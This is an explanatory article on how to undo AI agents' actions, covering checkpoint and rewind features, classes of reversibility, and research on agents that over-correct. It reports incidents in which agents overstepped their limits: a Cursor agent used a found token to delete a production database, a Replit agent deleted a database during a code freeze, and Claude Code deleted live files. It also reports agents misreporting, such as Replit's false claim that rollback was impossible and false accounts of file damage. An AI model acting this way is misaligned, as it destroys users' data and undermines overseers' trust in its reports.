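T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

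For the client meeting, the agent might move the calendar entry, book a room for Friday and then order lunch for delivery to that room. If the caterer doesn't deliver on Fridays, the software releases the room and then moves the entry back. It undoes the steps in reverse because later steps often rely on earlier ones. If the agent has already ordered lunch, the software should cancel it before releasing the room, or the caterer may deliver it to someone else's meeting.

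A saga requires a record of each completed step, with its inputs and result, and a compensating step for each one. Other people can still see the intermediate states, and a compensating step can itself fail. Retrying the release of a room is harmless, but retrying a refund might pay the customer twice. Restate, a system that helps programs survive crashes, gives compensating steps the same protection as the main work, according to its documentation, *Rollback on Failures*.

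Delayed sending is the only one of these methods that leaves no trace in the recipient's inbox. The software stores the message with a release time and sends it then unless somebody cancels first. Gmail allows a delay of at most 30 seconds, but a developer could build an email tool that holds routine messages for ten minutes. The tool should return "scheduled for 2:10 p.m." to the agent, not "sent". Otherwise the agent might tell a colleague that the client knows about Friday, and the user might cancel the email a minute later.

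### What current products restore

Most coding agents have some form of checkpoint or rewind, but the commands restore different things.

| Product and command | What it restores | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, rewind | Conversation, the agent's file edits, or both | Changes by shell commands, most edits by subagents, most edits from outside the session, linked files |
| Cursor, restore checkpoint | The agent's file changes | The user's own edits |
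| Gemini CLI, restore | All project files, the conversation and the pending tool call | Anything outside the project |
| Gemini CLI, rewind | Conversation, the agent's file edits, or both | The user's own edits and changes by shell commands |
| Copilot CLI, rewind | Conversation, with or without the files Copilot changed | Files the user has edited since, files over 10 MB |
| Replit, rollback | Files, conversation and settings, plus the development database if the user selects it | The production database |
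| Kiro, rewind | Conversation, in a new branch | All files |
| Cloudflare Code Mode, rollback | Whatever each tool's "revert" function reverses | Actions by tools that have no such function |

Only Cloudflare's rollback is designed to reverse changes in outside services, and developers have to write the reversals. The coding tools mainly restore files and conversations. According to Kiro's *Rewind*, its rewind command only starts a new conversation from an earlier turn, which might surprise people who have used rewind to restore files in Claude Code.

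Claude Code's checkpoints can't undo most edits made by subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a task. Anthropic recommends using Git to reverse those edits. Claude Code also keeps file copies for only the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, and by default it deletes them about 30 days after the session's last checkpoint.

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has a restore command that comes close to letting the user revise an action after it has run. According to Google's *Checkpointing*, when the user approves a change to a file, the program first copies the whole project into a separate, hidden Git repository. It also saves the conversation and the pending tool call. Restoring brings back the files and conversation and proposes the same call again, so the user can run it, change it or ignore it. The feature is off by default, and it can't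 undo edits made before the user turns it on.

Google's *Rewind* describes a second command in the same program, which can reverse the agent's edits without changing the conversation. The conversation still includes a record of those edits, so Google advises users to tell the model that the files have changed. Software could easily add that message automatically.

GitHub's documentation for Copilot CLI contradicts itself about whether rewinding can destroy the user's own work. The main text says rewinding restores only the files Copilot changed and skips any that the user has edited since. A warning on the same page says rewinding restores the entire workspace, reverses manual edits and deletes files created after the snapshot. GitHub's step-by-step guide repeats the warning. Until GitHub corrects one version, users are safer saving a copy of their own work before they rewind.

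Cursor, now Grok Build, keeps its checkpoints on the user's computer, separate from Git, and advises using them only for the agent's changes. In the forum thread *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, a user couldn't find the restore button, and a reply explained that cloud agents don't have one by design because their changes happen on a remote machine.

Replit, a service for building and running apps, saves database contents in its checkpoints but doesn't restore them by default. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, the user has to select database restoration as an extra option, and it covers only the development copy. Restoring a production database, the kind a Replit agent deleted in a 2025 incident, requires a separate procedure. Restoring only the code can break an app. If the agent renamed a database column on Tuesday and the user returns to Monday's code, that code will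 refer to a column name that no longer exists.

Users sometimes need to undo an undo. Replit lets them roll forward after going back too far, but the later checkpoints move to a separate branch once they make new changes. Copilot CLI removes the later messages and file records when it rewinds, so users can't roll forward.

Cloudflare's Code Mode undoes a run by going through its completed calls in reverse order and having each tool reverse its own calls. If one reversal fails, Code Mode continues with the rest and reports the failure at the end. The run is marked "rolled back" if at least one call was reversed, so a run that saved ten documents could be marked this way with nine of them still in place. An interface should list the result for each action, because most users would take "rolled back" to mean that all ten documents were gone.

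### Undoing one action among many

Restoring a checkpoint undoes everything the agent did after it, so a user can't use one to undo a step in the middle of a task and keep the later steps. In an example from Anthropic, Claude reorganizes a file in its first turn and adds tests in its second. The user can return to the point between the two turns, which removes the tests and keeps the reorganized file. Undoing the reorganization but keeping the tests would need a different method. Git can reverse a single earlier commit, but it reports a conflict if later commits changed the same lines.

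Conflicts are harder to detect when the steps affect different services. Suppose the agent has moved a client meeting from Thursday to Friday, booked a room, emailed the six attendees and ordered lunch. If the user then presses Undo beside the calendar change, restoring only the date would leave a room and lunch booked for Friday and six people expecting to meet that day. The interface should therefore show these remaining effects before the user confirms the undo.

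| Later step | Connection to the calendar change | What the interface could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Room booking | Same day and time as the meeting | Release the room and look for one on Thursday |
| Email to six people | Tells them to come on Friday | Draft a correction for the user to approve |
| Lunch order | Delivery on Friday | Cancel the order or move it, if the caterer allows |
| Agenda | None | Keep it |

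To build this list, the software has to know which steps depend on which. It can record where the inputs to each call came from. If the lunch order took its date directly from the updated calendar entry, the link is easy to store. But often the model writes "Friday" into the order because the date is somewhere in its context, leaving no link to record. The software could search later steps for the same date or ask the model which ones would be affected. Both methods can miss steps, so the interface should call the list "steps that may be affected" and not suggest that it is complete.

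The software also needs to check what has changed since the agent acted. If a colleague has moved the meeting from 2 p.m. to 4 p.m. on Friday, the entry no longer contains what the agent wrote, and an automatic undo would overwrite the colleague's change. The software could follow the rule in GitHub's main text and skip anything whose contents have changed, provided the interface told the user why the undo was skipped.

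Qoder's coding agent shows the size of a rewind before the user confirms it, with a message such as "Rewinding now will revert 3 files (+42 -17)". This helps the user catch a rewind that goes much too far, but it doesn't show whether the remaining files will still work together, which the user needs to know when undoing one step among many.

Some agents also keep long-term memory, which consists of notes they reuse in later conversations. After the meeting is moved back to Thursday, the agent's notes may still list it for Friday. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a new version of the entire memory each time the agent writes to it. A user can ask in ordinary words to go back, and the software finds the version whose description best matches the request. In tests, agents with this system were more reliable than agents that relied on prompts alone at answering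 questions as if the later information had never arrived. But the whole memory goes back at once, so if the agent has since learned that the client's office has moved, it loses the new address too. ChronoMem doesn't reverse any effects outside the agent's memory.

### When the agent decides to undo

An agent can also start a reversal without a request from the user. Much of this work builds on two earlier systems. GoEX (2024), from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, ran actions that a model proposed. Its designers argued that people can often judge an action more easily after seeing its result, so they combined an undo feature with limits on the damage an action could do. STRATUS (2025) uses several agents to repair faults in cloud services. As Kang and colleagues describe it, STRATUS works in small batches of actions, and an "undo agent" keeps a list of what the system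 has done. The system keeps or reverses each batch according to a measure of the problem's severity.

Newer tools are designed to improve decisions about when to go back and how far. The system in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) saves a checkpoint of the agent's environment and context before each action. The agent can request a rollback, but a second model reviews the request and may have the agent continue instead. The second model also runs reviews at intervals, in case the agent has failed to detect that it is stuck.

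If the reviewer chooses a rollback, the system finds the part of the task where the problem probably began. It then looks for the latest checkpoint in that part from which the agent could avoid the same failure, because going back further would discard good work.

The system also gives the agent notes from the abandoned attempt but leaves out claims that the rollback has made false. For example, if an agent booked a room and then found that it seats only four people, the system would keep the note about the room's capacity but drop the one saying the room is booked. Across three sets of long tasks, the method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points over the alternatives. Unlike a client's inbox, the test environments could be returned to an earlier state.

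POLAR, the system from Kang and colleagues, checks whether an action can be undone before the agent takes it. A person first lists, for each tool, the actions that could reverse or compensate for its effects. POLAR uses this list and the current data to find a sequence of reversing steps, and scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores w, the person's confidence in that entry. A compensating action scores w(1 − L), where L is the loss from the reversal, such as a cancellation fee. An action with an outside effect scores 0. The sequence's score is the lowest of its step scores, and POLAR blocks the agent's action if that score is below 0.80.

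With invented numbers, the calendar change for the client meeting might score 0.95. The room booking, with w = 0.9 and a small cancellation fee (L = 0.1), would score 0.81, and both actions would pass. The email would score 0, so the software would block it and any sequence that contains it. Blocking every email would make the agent useless for this errand, so an approval prompt would be a better response to a low score. POLAR has an optional confirmation prompt, but its main tests used automatic blocking.

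Those tests show that automatic blocking can prevent a lot of useful work. Kang and colleagues tried six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Average task scores were higher with POLAR in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models did better on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. But for the model that scored highest on the airline tasks without POLAR, adding POLAR lowered the retail score from 0.383 to 0.173. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so they don't show whether blocking that work made the agents safer. The reversing steps are also only planned, and POLAR doesn't test whether they would work.

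### Agents that "fix" correct work

An agent that can reverse its own actions may also undo correct work when someone wrongly blames it for a problem. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this with 365 tasks in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*. They counted only runs in which the work was correct before the accusation. The agent could find supporting evidence in its files, but the facts that would settle the matter were in outside systems it couldn't reach. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing information.

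In one task, an infrastructure leader blames a website's security certificate setting for a mismatch and asks the agent to fix it. No replacement certificate is available, so removing the setting would cut off secure connections to the site. GPT-5.6 Sol recognized this and removed the setting anyway. Three other models kept it and asked for the certificate provider to check.

The over-correction rate measures damage as the share of runs in which the agent's final work failed at least one check in a fixed set, such as 60 attempts to connect to the website. It therefore counts slight damage and total failure equally. Across 14 models running in Claude Code, the rate ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06% for MiniMax-M2.7. The average share of checks that failed was 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 47.4% for MiniMax-M2.7.

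Weaker models usually accepted the blame and then did the damage. Stronger models did damage less often, but when they did, they had often already found and cited the evidence in favor of the work. This happened in about 59% of the damaging runs by Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Better investigation is therefore not enough to prevent the problem.

How often a model damaged correct work also depended on the software around it. Grok 4.5 did so in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode, another coding agent. MiniMax-M3 did less damage in OpenCode than in Claude Code, so neither program was safer for every model.

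Mao and colleagues then tried three safeguards with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, running each model in four agent programs. The table combines all the runs.

| Safeguard | Runs with any damage | Average share of checks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.89% | 34.38% |
| An instruction to require new evidence before reversing verified work | 13.15% | 11.38% |
| Software that blocks destructive actions until the agent cites such evidence or a user confirms again | 11.91% | 9.56% |
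| The same block, switched on only when the agent seems to be accepting false blame or ignoring evidence | 10.82% | 8.88% |

Requiring evidence or a second confirmation cut the over-correction rate from 41.89% of runs to 11.91%. The written instruction did nearly as well and takes only one paragraph to add. Software enforcement still has an advantage, since it can stop the action after the agent has accepted the blame.

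These results probably overstate how well the safeguards would work in ordinary use, because every accusation in the study was false and blocking a reversal was always right. Mao and colleagues leave true accusations to future work. When an agent has made a mistake, the proof may also be in a system it can't reach, and a rule that accepts only evidence from the agent's own files would delay a necessary repair. A second confirmation avoids that delay, but it offers little protection if the person confirming also made the false accusation.

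The confirmation is more likely to help if it includes the evidence. Suppose a colleague tells the agent that it moved the client meeting to the wrong day and should move it back. The agent can see that the user asked for Friday, but not whether the user and the client have since agreed on another day by phone. It should leave the meeting where it is and ask the user: "A colleague says the meeting should be on Thursday. You asked me to move it to Friday, and I've told all six people. Should I move it back?"

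## Which completed actions can be put back exactly?

An undo command can finish without an error and still leave things different from how they were. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for putting a completed action back exactly:

1. The software has a full record of the earlier state, from a version history or from a copy it made before the action.
2. The user already has permission to write that state back and doesn't need anyone else to step in.
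3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An action can meet some of these conditions but not others. Suppose an agent removes a colleague from a shared folder, and the system logs exactly which permissions the colleague had. If only an administrator can grant those permissions, the user can't restore them, even though the log shows what they were.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) calls it "phantom compensation" when a reversal succeeds but an outsider's reaction remains, as when a company withdraws an offer that a supplier has already acted on. Trofimov and Novikov see only one remedy, which is to control who can observe an effect before it is final.

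### The five classes

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest how freely an agent may take actions in each class. The table applies the classes to the meeting and adds an example from their registry, which lists real tools and the class of each.

| Class | What recovery is possible | Example from the meeting | Example from the registry | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
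| R0, no effect | None needed | Reading the attendees' calendars | Listing the changes ready for a Git commit | Act without asking |
| R1, restorable | Exact restoration | Moving the calendar entry, if the software kept the old values | Making a Git commit | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ordering lunch from a caterer with a fixed cancellation fee | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within a budget the user has approved |
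| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Booking a room that only the office manager can release | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | None | Emailing the client's staff | Changing rows in a database | Never act without the user's explicit approval |

Sources disagree on how to class the email. Zhai and colleagues class such messages as compensable, as does *Task-State Governance*, which reserves "irreversible" for actions such as deleting account archives or completing a financial settlement. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can later delete the stored message. Under R2, a user could approve a budget in advance and let the agent email clients without further approval, while R4 requires a decision on every email. R4 seems right for an email to the client's staff,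 because they may act on it before a correction arrives.

The calendar entry is harder to classify because moving it may notify the client's staff. Waghmare and Sufi treat such notifications as incidental and class the action as R1 because the entry itself can be put back. This is hard to reconcile with their condition that no outsider has seen the change. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counted every notification could choose a higher class, and that the line between intended disclosure and incidental notification needs clearer guidance. An interface would do better to treat a private entry as R1 and to ask before moving one that clients can see.

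One tool can belong to several classes, depending on its inputs. A file-editing tool has no effect when it only previews a change, but it overwrites text in normal use. Waghmare and Sufi therefore give each tool the class of its broadest effect, and lower the class only when the inputs match a narrow form that a rule describes. A rule can't just look for words that suggest an action is safe, because a database query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading data, can still call a function that changes something. Tools missing from the registry count as R4 unless they carry usable hints from a trusted maker.

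Saving a copy can also lower the class of a private file edit to R1. The software has to confirm that the copy exists before the agent makes the edit. If the copying fails, the edit keeps its higher class. *When Agents Act Unwatched* concludes that the interface should identify actions that nobody can repair, and that the user should get more evidence and independent review before the agent takes them.

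### When a colleague edits the file before the undo

A saved copy meets the need for a record, but writing it back can do new damage. Waghmare and Sufi tested this in 48 trials on four short text files that differed only in their characters and line endings. In each trial an agent's edit was the mistake to undo. They tried three ways of undoing it:

- restoring the whole saved file,
- restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since,
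- merging, which compares the saved file, the agent's version and the current version, and takes out only the agent's changes.

All four files gave the same result in every situation.

| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only an unchanged file | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edited the file | Original text returned | Original text returned | Original text returned |
| A colleague edited a separate paragraph | Original text returned; colleague's edit erased | No undo; colleague's edit kept | Agent's edit removed; colleague's edit kept |
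| A colleague edited the same line | Original text returned; colleague's edit erased | No undo; colleague's edit kept | No undo; colleague's edit kept |

In the other 12 trials the software couldn't save a copy, so it withheld the agent's edit.

Restoring the whole file brought back the original text in all 12 trials where a copy existed, but in eight of those trials it also destroyed a colleague's work. A test that checks only for a return to the starting state would give this method a perfect score, because it would not check whether later legitimate work was preserved.

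The user usually wants the file as it would be if the colleague had edited it but the agent hadn't. Software can work that out when the two edits are in separate paragraphs, but not when they are on the same line, because the colleague was editing the agent's words and might have written something different without them. Leaving the file alone is then the safe response, although the agent's mistake remains until a person corrects it.

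### Undo in a database

The same conflict is easier to miss in a database. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool create a table in a SQLite database, then undid this by deleting the table. In one pair of trials, somebody had added a row to the table before the undo. Deleting the table also deleted that row, and the database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

In another pair, the agent changed a value in one row and then somebody else changed a different row. The undo correctly restored the agent's row and left the other one alone. Because the other person's change remained, the database no longer matched its starting state. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore have failed this undo even though it worked, while passing the undo that lost data.

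The second undo worked because the software had saved the old value and would restore it only if the row still contained what the agent wrote. When somebody had since changed the same row, the condition was not met and the newer value stayed in place. The database's ROLLBACK command could not undo the update because it cancels only pending changes, and the tool had already made the update permanent before it reported back.

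An undo can leave behind differences that few users would mind. When the new table numbered its rows automatically, SQLite created an internal table to keep count, and that table was still there, empty, after the undo. Because the restoration isn't exact, the registry places table creation in R2 rather than R1.

### A documented Git undo and a pending merge

Git's manual has a recipe headed "Undo a commit and redo" that uses a soft reset, which moves a project's history back to an earlier commit and leaves the files as they are. More recent wording in the manual lists merges, which combine two lines of work, among the operations a reset can undo.

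Waghmare and Sufi found that a soft reset fully reversed an ordinary commit in both of their trials. When the agent's commit had completed a merge, the reset restored the history, the files and the list of changes ready to commit, but Git lost the markers showing that a merge was in progress. A developer who then committed again would record an ordinary edit, and the project's history wouldn't show that two lines of work had been merged. The R1 label for commits therefore needs the condition that no merge is pending. The trials covered only this recovery method, and another might have kept the markers.

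The undo failed in a worse way when a colleague had committed after the agent. It went back one commit, as instructed, which removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's mistake in place. The colleague's file was still on disk, so the work was recoverable. Checking first whether the agent's commit was still the latest prevented the undo from removing the wrong commit, but the agent's mistake still wasn't undone.

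These Git and database results come from 16 situations, each with two versions of the text. The later edits always finished before the undo began, so the trials don't show what happens if a colleague saves a file while the software is restoring it. Waghmare and Sufi's test programs did the restoring and merging, not the classifier, so an application that adopts the five classes still has to build its own undo.

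### Closing a browser tab

An agent that tidies browser tabs might close one where the user has been writing. To test whether the draft could be recovered, Waghmare and Sufi typed two sample drafts into web forms in Chromium, Firefox and Safari, closed the tab, and tried two ways of getting the text back.

| How the page kept the draft | Open the page again, any browser | Reopen the closed tab, Chromium and Firefox | Reopen the closed tab, Safari |
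|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Lost | Recovered | Lost |
| Saved for the current tab session | Lost | Recovered | Lost |
| Saved in the browser after every change | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered |
| Only the first edit saved | First edit only | Recovered | First edit only |
| Rich editor, nothing saved | Lost | Lost | Lost |

None of the three browsers restored an unsaved draft from a rich editor, which lets people format text within the page. In Chromium and Firefox, an unsaved draft in a plain text box survived reopening a tab but not restarting the whole browser.

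Waghmare and Sufi ran Safari through its normal desktop interface but controlled the other two browsers through automation. That or another difference in setup could have affected the results, so they don't prove that Safari is worse at recovering text. The trials do show that a tool's name isn't enough to determine its class. "Close tab" might be harmless on a page that saves every keystroke but destroy an hour's work on one that saves nothing, yet the registry always classifies it as R3. An agent could avoid this uncertainty by leaving open any tab with unsaved text.

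### Restoring a saved copy or writing a new undo

Some companies now let software revise an agent's instructions based on records of its failures. Undoing a bad revision is simple if the old instructions still exist. Otherwise, a model has to write something that reverses the change.

Wang and Qi (2026) compared the two in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, using a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline customers. They measured the share of tasks whose result, pass or fail, was the same after the undo as before the change. Agents vary from run to run, so even an unchanged agent repeated its result on only 95% of tasks.

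Restoring the saved instructions also gave 95%, as expected, since identical instructions should produce the same behavior. Without the saved copy, a model wrote three undos, which matched the original results on 75%, 83% and 90% of tasks. The unchanged agent scored 98% on that set, so all three undos left the agent measurably different. They were close rewrites of one another, so they test only one kind of undo. The platform's automatic check had refused all three, and Wang and Qi ran them only to see what they would have done.

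Wang and Qi then measured the effect of revisions before any reversal. They ran each of three revised sets of instructions on 50 tasks. The results changed on 24%, 28% and 24% of tasks, compared with 8% when the instructions stayed the same. After allowing for that ordinary variation, the revisions changed the results of about 17% of tasks.

The average score barely moved, because 20 results changed from pass to fail and 18 from fail to pass. A company that watched only the average would probably have seen nothing wrong. But better results for other customers don't help a customer whose booking the agent mishandled, nor does restoring the old instructions the next day. A saved copy or a newly written undo can't take back answers the agent has given or calls it has made. The customers were simulated, and the experiments covered only changes to written instructions, not to the model's weights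 or its tools.

### Can a tool's own hints identify irreversible actions?

To use the five classes, an application has to know what each tool does. Makers of tools for the Model Context Protocol can attach four yes-or-no hints, which a blog post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) explains:

- **Read-only**: the tool changes nothing.
- **Destructive**: the tool's changes remove or replace something rather than only adding to it.
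- **Idempotent**: repeating the call with the same inputs is safe.
- **Open-world**: the tool deals with outside systems or people.

If a tool's maker gives no hints, an application should assume the worst on all four. It should also distrust hints from makers it doesn't know, because a tool marked read-only can still delete files.

The destructive hint doesn't show whether an action can be undone. Sending an email only adds a message, so a developer could fairly mark the email tool as non-destructive, though nobody can take the message back. Rewriting a paragraph in a private file is destructive, but it can be reversed completely from a saved copy. Trofimov and Novikov point out that the four hints also don't cover compensation, meaning how to cancel a completed action and what that would cost.

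Many tools also lack useful hints. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) ran a random sample of locally installed tool servers and found that 58.8% of their 2,766 tools had no hints. Each server labeled either all of its tools or none. Trofimov and Novikov counted hints on 98,291 tools that run remotely. The destructive hint was present on 65.8% of them, but most of those tools were also marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. The hint carried information for only 12.9% of tools, and only 3.1% were marked destructive. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools, but excluding it hardly changes the 12.9% and 3.1% figures.

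Even an accurate hint may have no effect. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the code of 41 open-source agent applications and toolkits to see what happens by default when an agent calls a tool. In 39 of them, a destructive hint made no difference, because the software either asked the user for confirmation regardless of the hint or didn't ask at all. The exceptions were Codex, which decides partly from the hints, and Qwen Code, which has a model decide. This seems to conflict with the blog post, which calls confirmation prompts the most common use of hints. The read-only hint may explain part of the discrepancy, since some applications, such as VS Code, use it to skip prompts.

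Waghmare and Sufi measured how well the hints could replace their classes. Their registry covers 536 tools from 20 servers, and they found comparable hints for 481. They translated read-only tools to R0 and other open-world tools to R4. Among the rest, destructive tools became R3 and non-destructive ones R1. The translated class differed from the registry's for 118 of the 481 tools, or about a quarter. It was more cautious for 85 of them and less cautious for 33.

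If the user is prompted for every tool rated R2 or higher, the difference would change whether a prompt appears for 61 of these tools. Relying on the hints would add prompts for 41 and remove them for 20. Ten tools listed as irreversible in the registry had a read-only hint. All 13 compensable tools with hints were misclassified, because no combination of hints translates to R2.

### How far to trust the labels

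A mismatch between the hints and the registry doesn't show which is right. The registry's labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with help from AI. To check them, Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148. Of those ratings, 75 matched the registry's, 67 were higher and six were lower.

The check also wasn't independent. Sufi is a coauthor, and he made 139 of the 148 ratings by approving an AI model's suggestions in batches. At least one suggestion was wrong. The model rated a browser search tool as having no effect, although the tool has an option that writes the results to a file.

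The disagreements fell mostly in the middle of the scale. The ratings matched for 28 of the 34 tools labeled R0 and 30 of the 34 labeled R4. Of the 31 tools labeled R1, Sufi agreed with one. He rated 15 of the others only compensable, ten hard to recover and five irreversible. The overall match of 51% somewhat understates agreement across the registry, because the sample deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would raise the match to about 74%. But a wrong label matters most in R1, the class in which an agent can change something without asking.

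Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it, as with the calendar entry. Better definitions might resolve that. Waghmare and Sufi also ran 738 checks of their rules for lowering a tool's class, and all passed. The checks show that the software follows the rules as written, but not that the rules are right, because the expected answers came from the same rules.

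### Do the classes reduce approval requests?

An interface that recognizes reversible actions should need fewer prompts, since it can let those actions run. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on 2,158 recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, comparing their full system with a simple rule that prompts the user before any write action. Their system also tracks what the agent has read. Once the agent has read any data, the system treats every action that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

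In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the system made 1,904 requests and the simple rule made 1,895, so the classes slightly increased the number of requests. Airline, retail and telecom tasks accounted for 1,819 of the system's requests, and the simple rule made the same number on those tasks. Letting the agent save a copy before file edits would have removed only one request across all 1,209 runs.

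The extra requests did add some protection. In 29 of the runs with planted instructions, Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action that carried out the attack. Their system would have paused all 29, while the simple rule would have paused 18. That difference depends entirely on treating web page visits as a way to leak data, because both rules pause 18 if the visits count as ordinary reading. No one answered the requests, so these figures don't measure how many attacks users would have stopped.

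The benchmarks may also understate the reduction in prompts for other kinds of work, such as coding. Their agents mostly changed bookings, orders and accounts, and the runs contained only 59 additions to files. A coding agent spends much of its time editing files that nobody else has open, and many of those edits could qualify as R1 if reliable copies were saved. An agent that handles email and client meetings would probably still have to show most of the prompts.

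## What goes wrong when a reversal is promised?

A promise about undo can be wrong in three ways:

- The interface offers an undo that restores only part of what the agent changed, or works only in some situations.
- The agent tells the user that an action can be undone when it can't.
- The agent tells the user that an action can't be undone when it can.

False promises lead people to approve actions they would otherwise have refused. False denials lead them to abandon data they could still recover.

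### One deletion, two sets of rules

Railway, which hosts applications and databases, used to give customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a storage volume, but only if they had deleted it from the dashboard. Deletions made through the API, which other programs use, took effect immediately. In April 2026, this difference caught two customers by surprise within two weeks.

antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, asked for help after using the API to delete the wrong one of two volumes, which held production data. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window covered only dashboard deletions, and that the API documentation described the deletion as permanent. Both pages were accurate, but a customer who had read only the one about volumes would have expected two days to change their mind.

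Eleven days later, on April 24, an agent made the same kind of deletion. Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment for PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent had a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it without being asked. It found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete the volume that held the company's production database. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that some rental firms then couldn't find records for people arriving to collect their cars.

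At first the loss looked permanent. The founder, Jer Crane, said that the backups had been deleted along with the volume and that the newest remaining restore point was months old. Railway initially indicated that it couldn't recover the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Three days after the deletion, Railway's chief executive told Crane that the company had recovered it. According to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the API call had made the backups look unavailable on screen, but Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

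In this incident, the dashboard's undo window suggested a protection that the API didn't have, and the backup screen then made the loss look permanent when it wasn't. Since offsite copies existed, the first customer's data may also have been recoverable, but the employee's reply didn't offer to look for a copy, and the support thread closed automatically.

Recovering the database didn't undo the disruption. Rental firms had already started rebuilding records by hand, and someone would have had to reconcile any bookings made in those three days with the restored data.

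On May 1, Railway (2026) announced that volume deletions through the API now have the same 48-hour delay. That closes the gap if somebody learns of the deletion in time. Railway's dashboard sends an email with a restoration link when a customer deletes a volume. Such a message is even more important when an agent deletes the volume, since the customer may not know about the deletion.

### Backups that fail when somebody needs them

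People also count on backups to reverse a loss, and they often discover that a backup has failed only after losing the original. In October 2026 the Swedish edition of *The Challenge*, a reality TV show, lost the finished edit of an entire season weeks before its premiere. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production company's server had deleted it, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed human factors and a failed backup system.

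Reports differ on how firmly TV4 rejected the AI explanation. In Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, TV4 attributes the loss to people, not AI, while Digital Trends reports that TV4's program director did not entirely rule out AI involvement. Either way, the damage lasted because there was no backup. The raw footage survived, so the team can edit the season again, but that will take months, and the premiere has moved from November 22 to 2027.

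A backup is also unreliable if the agent can delete it along with the original. TechRadar's *I broke something* describes a developer who told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the live files alone. A test folder contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another location. While cleaning up, the agent followed them and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. It also destroyed the stored file contents and history in the project's local Git repository. Git could still list thousands of filenames, so the project might have looked recoverable, but Git could no longer restore the files' contents.

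The story comes from a Reddit post that has since been deleted, so it is weaker evidence than the PocketOS case, which both companies discussed publicly. It still illustrates why an interface shouldn't promise recovery just because a backup appears in a list. Trying to restore a sample file would be a much better test of whether recovery works. The agent did tell the developer immediately: "stop and read this. I broke something."

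### The Replit agent's false denial

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent. The agent deleted the app's production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes. It then told Lemkin that rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin soon found that the rollback worked, according to posts quoted by the AI Incident Database.

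Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while Replit spokesperson Patrick Purvis credited the product's checkpoints. In both accounts, the agent was wrong. Purvis says in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that the agent had "hallucinated" the answer, and that Replit had since made it search the company's documentation to give users more accurate information.

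Searching the documentation is an improvement, but documentation describes what the product can usually restore, not whether a usable copy of this particular database exists. The wording could also easily leave a reader unsure whether rollback covers a production database. The Stack quotes a description of rollback, apparently Replit's own, that includes "any database changes" but refers to the "entire development environment". An agent would do better to request a list of the available restore points and report what it finds.

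Replit also changed the product. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent only plans.

If an agent wrongly says that an action can't be undone, a user who believes it can lose the chance to undo it. For example, when a service keeps deleted data for 48 hours, a user who is told on Friday evening that everything is gone may not check until Monday, after the copy has expired. They might also start rebuilding the data by hand, which takes time and makes a later restoration harder to merge.

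### Can users trust what an agent tells them about recovery?

Agents also give false assurances. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the analysis of 290 public reports of file damage, found that the agent gave a false account of what had happened in 11% of the cases where its reaction was known. One agent, for example, made up recovery steps, and another claimed "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. In 68% of cases the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 21% it recognized the harm and apologized.

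Where the reports showed whether recovery was possible, 31% of cases were easy to recover, 29% took substantial effort and 40% involved at least some permanent loss. An agent has to check each case, because always answering "it's gone" would have been wrong in most of these cases and always promising full recovery would have been wrong in 40%. People probably report bad losses more often than minor ones, so ordinary mistakes may be easier to reverse.

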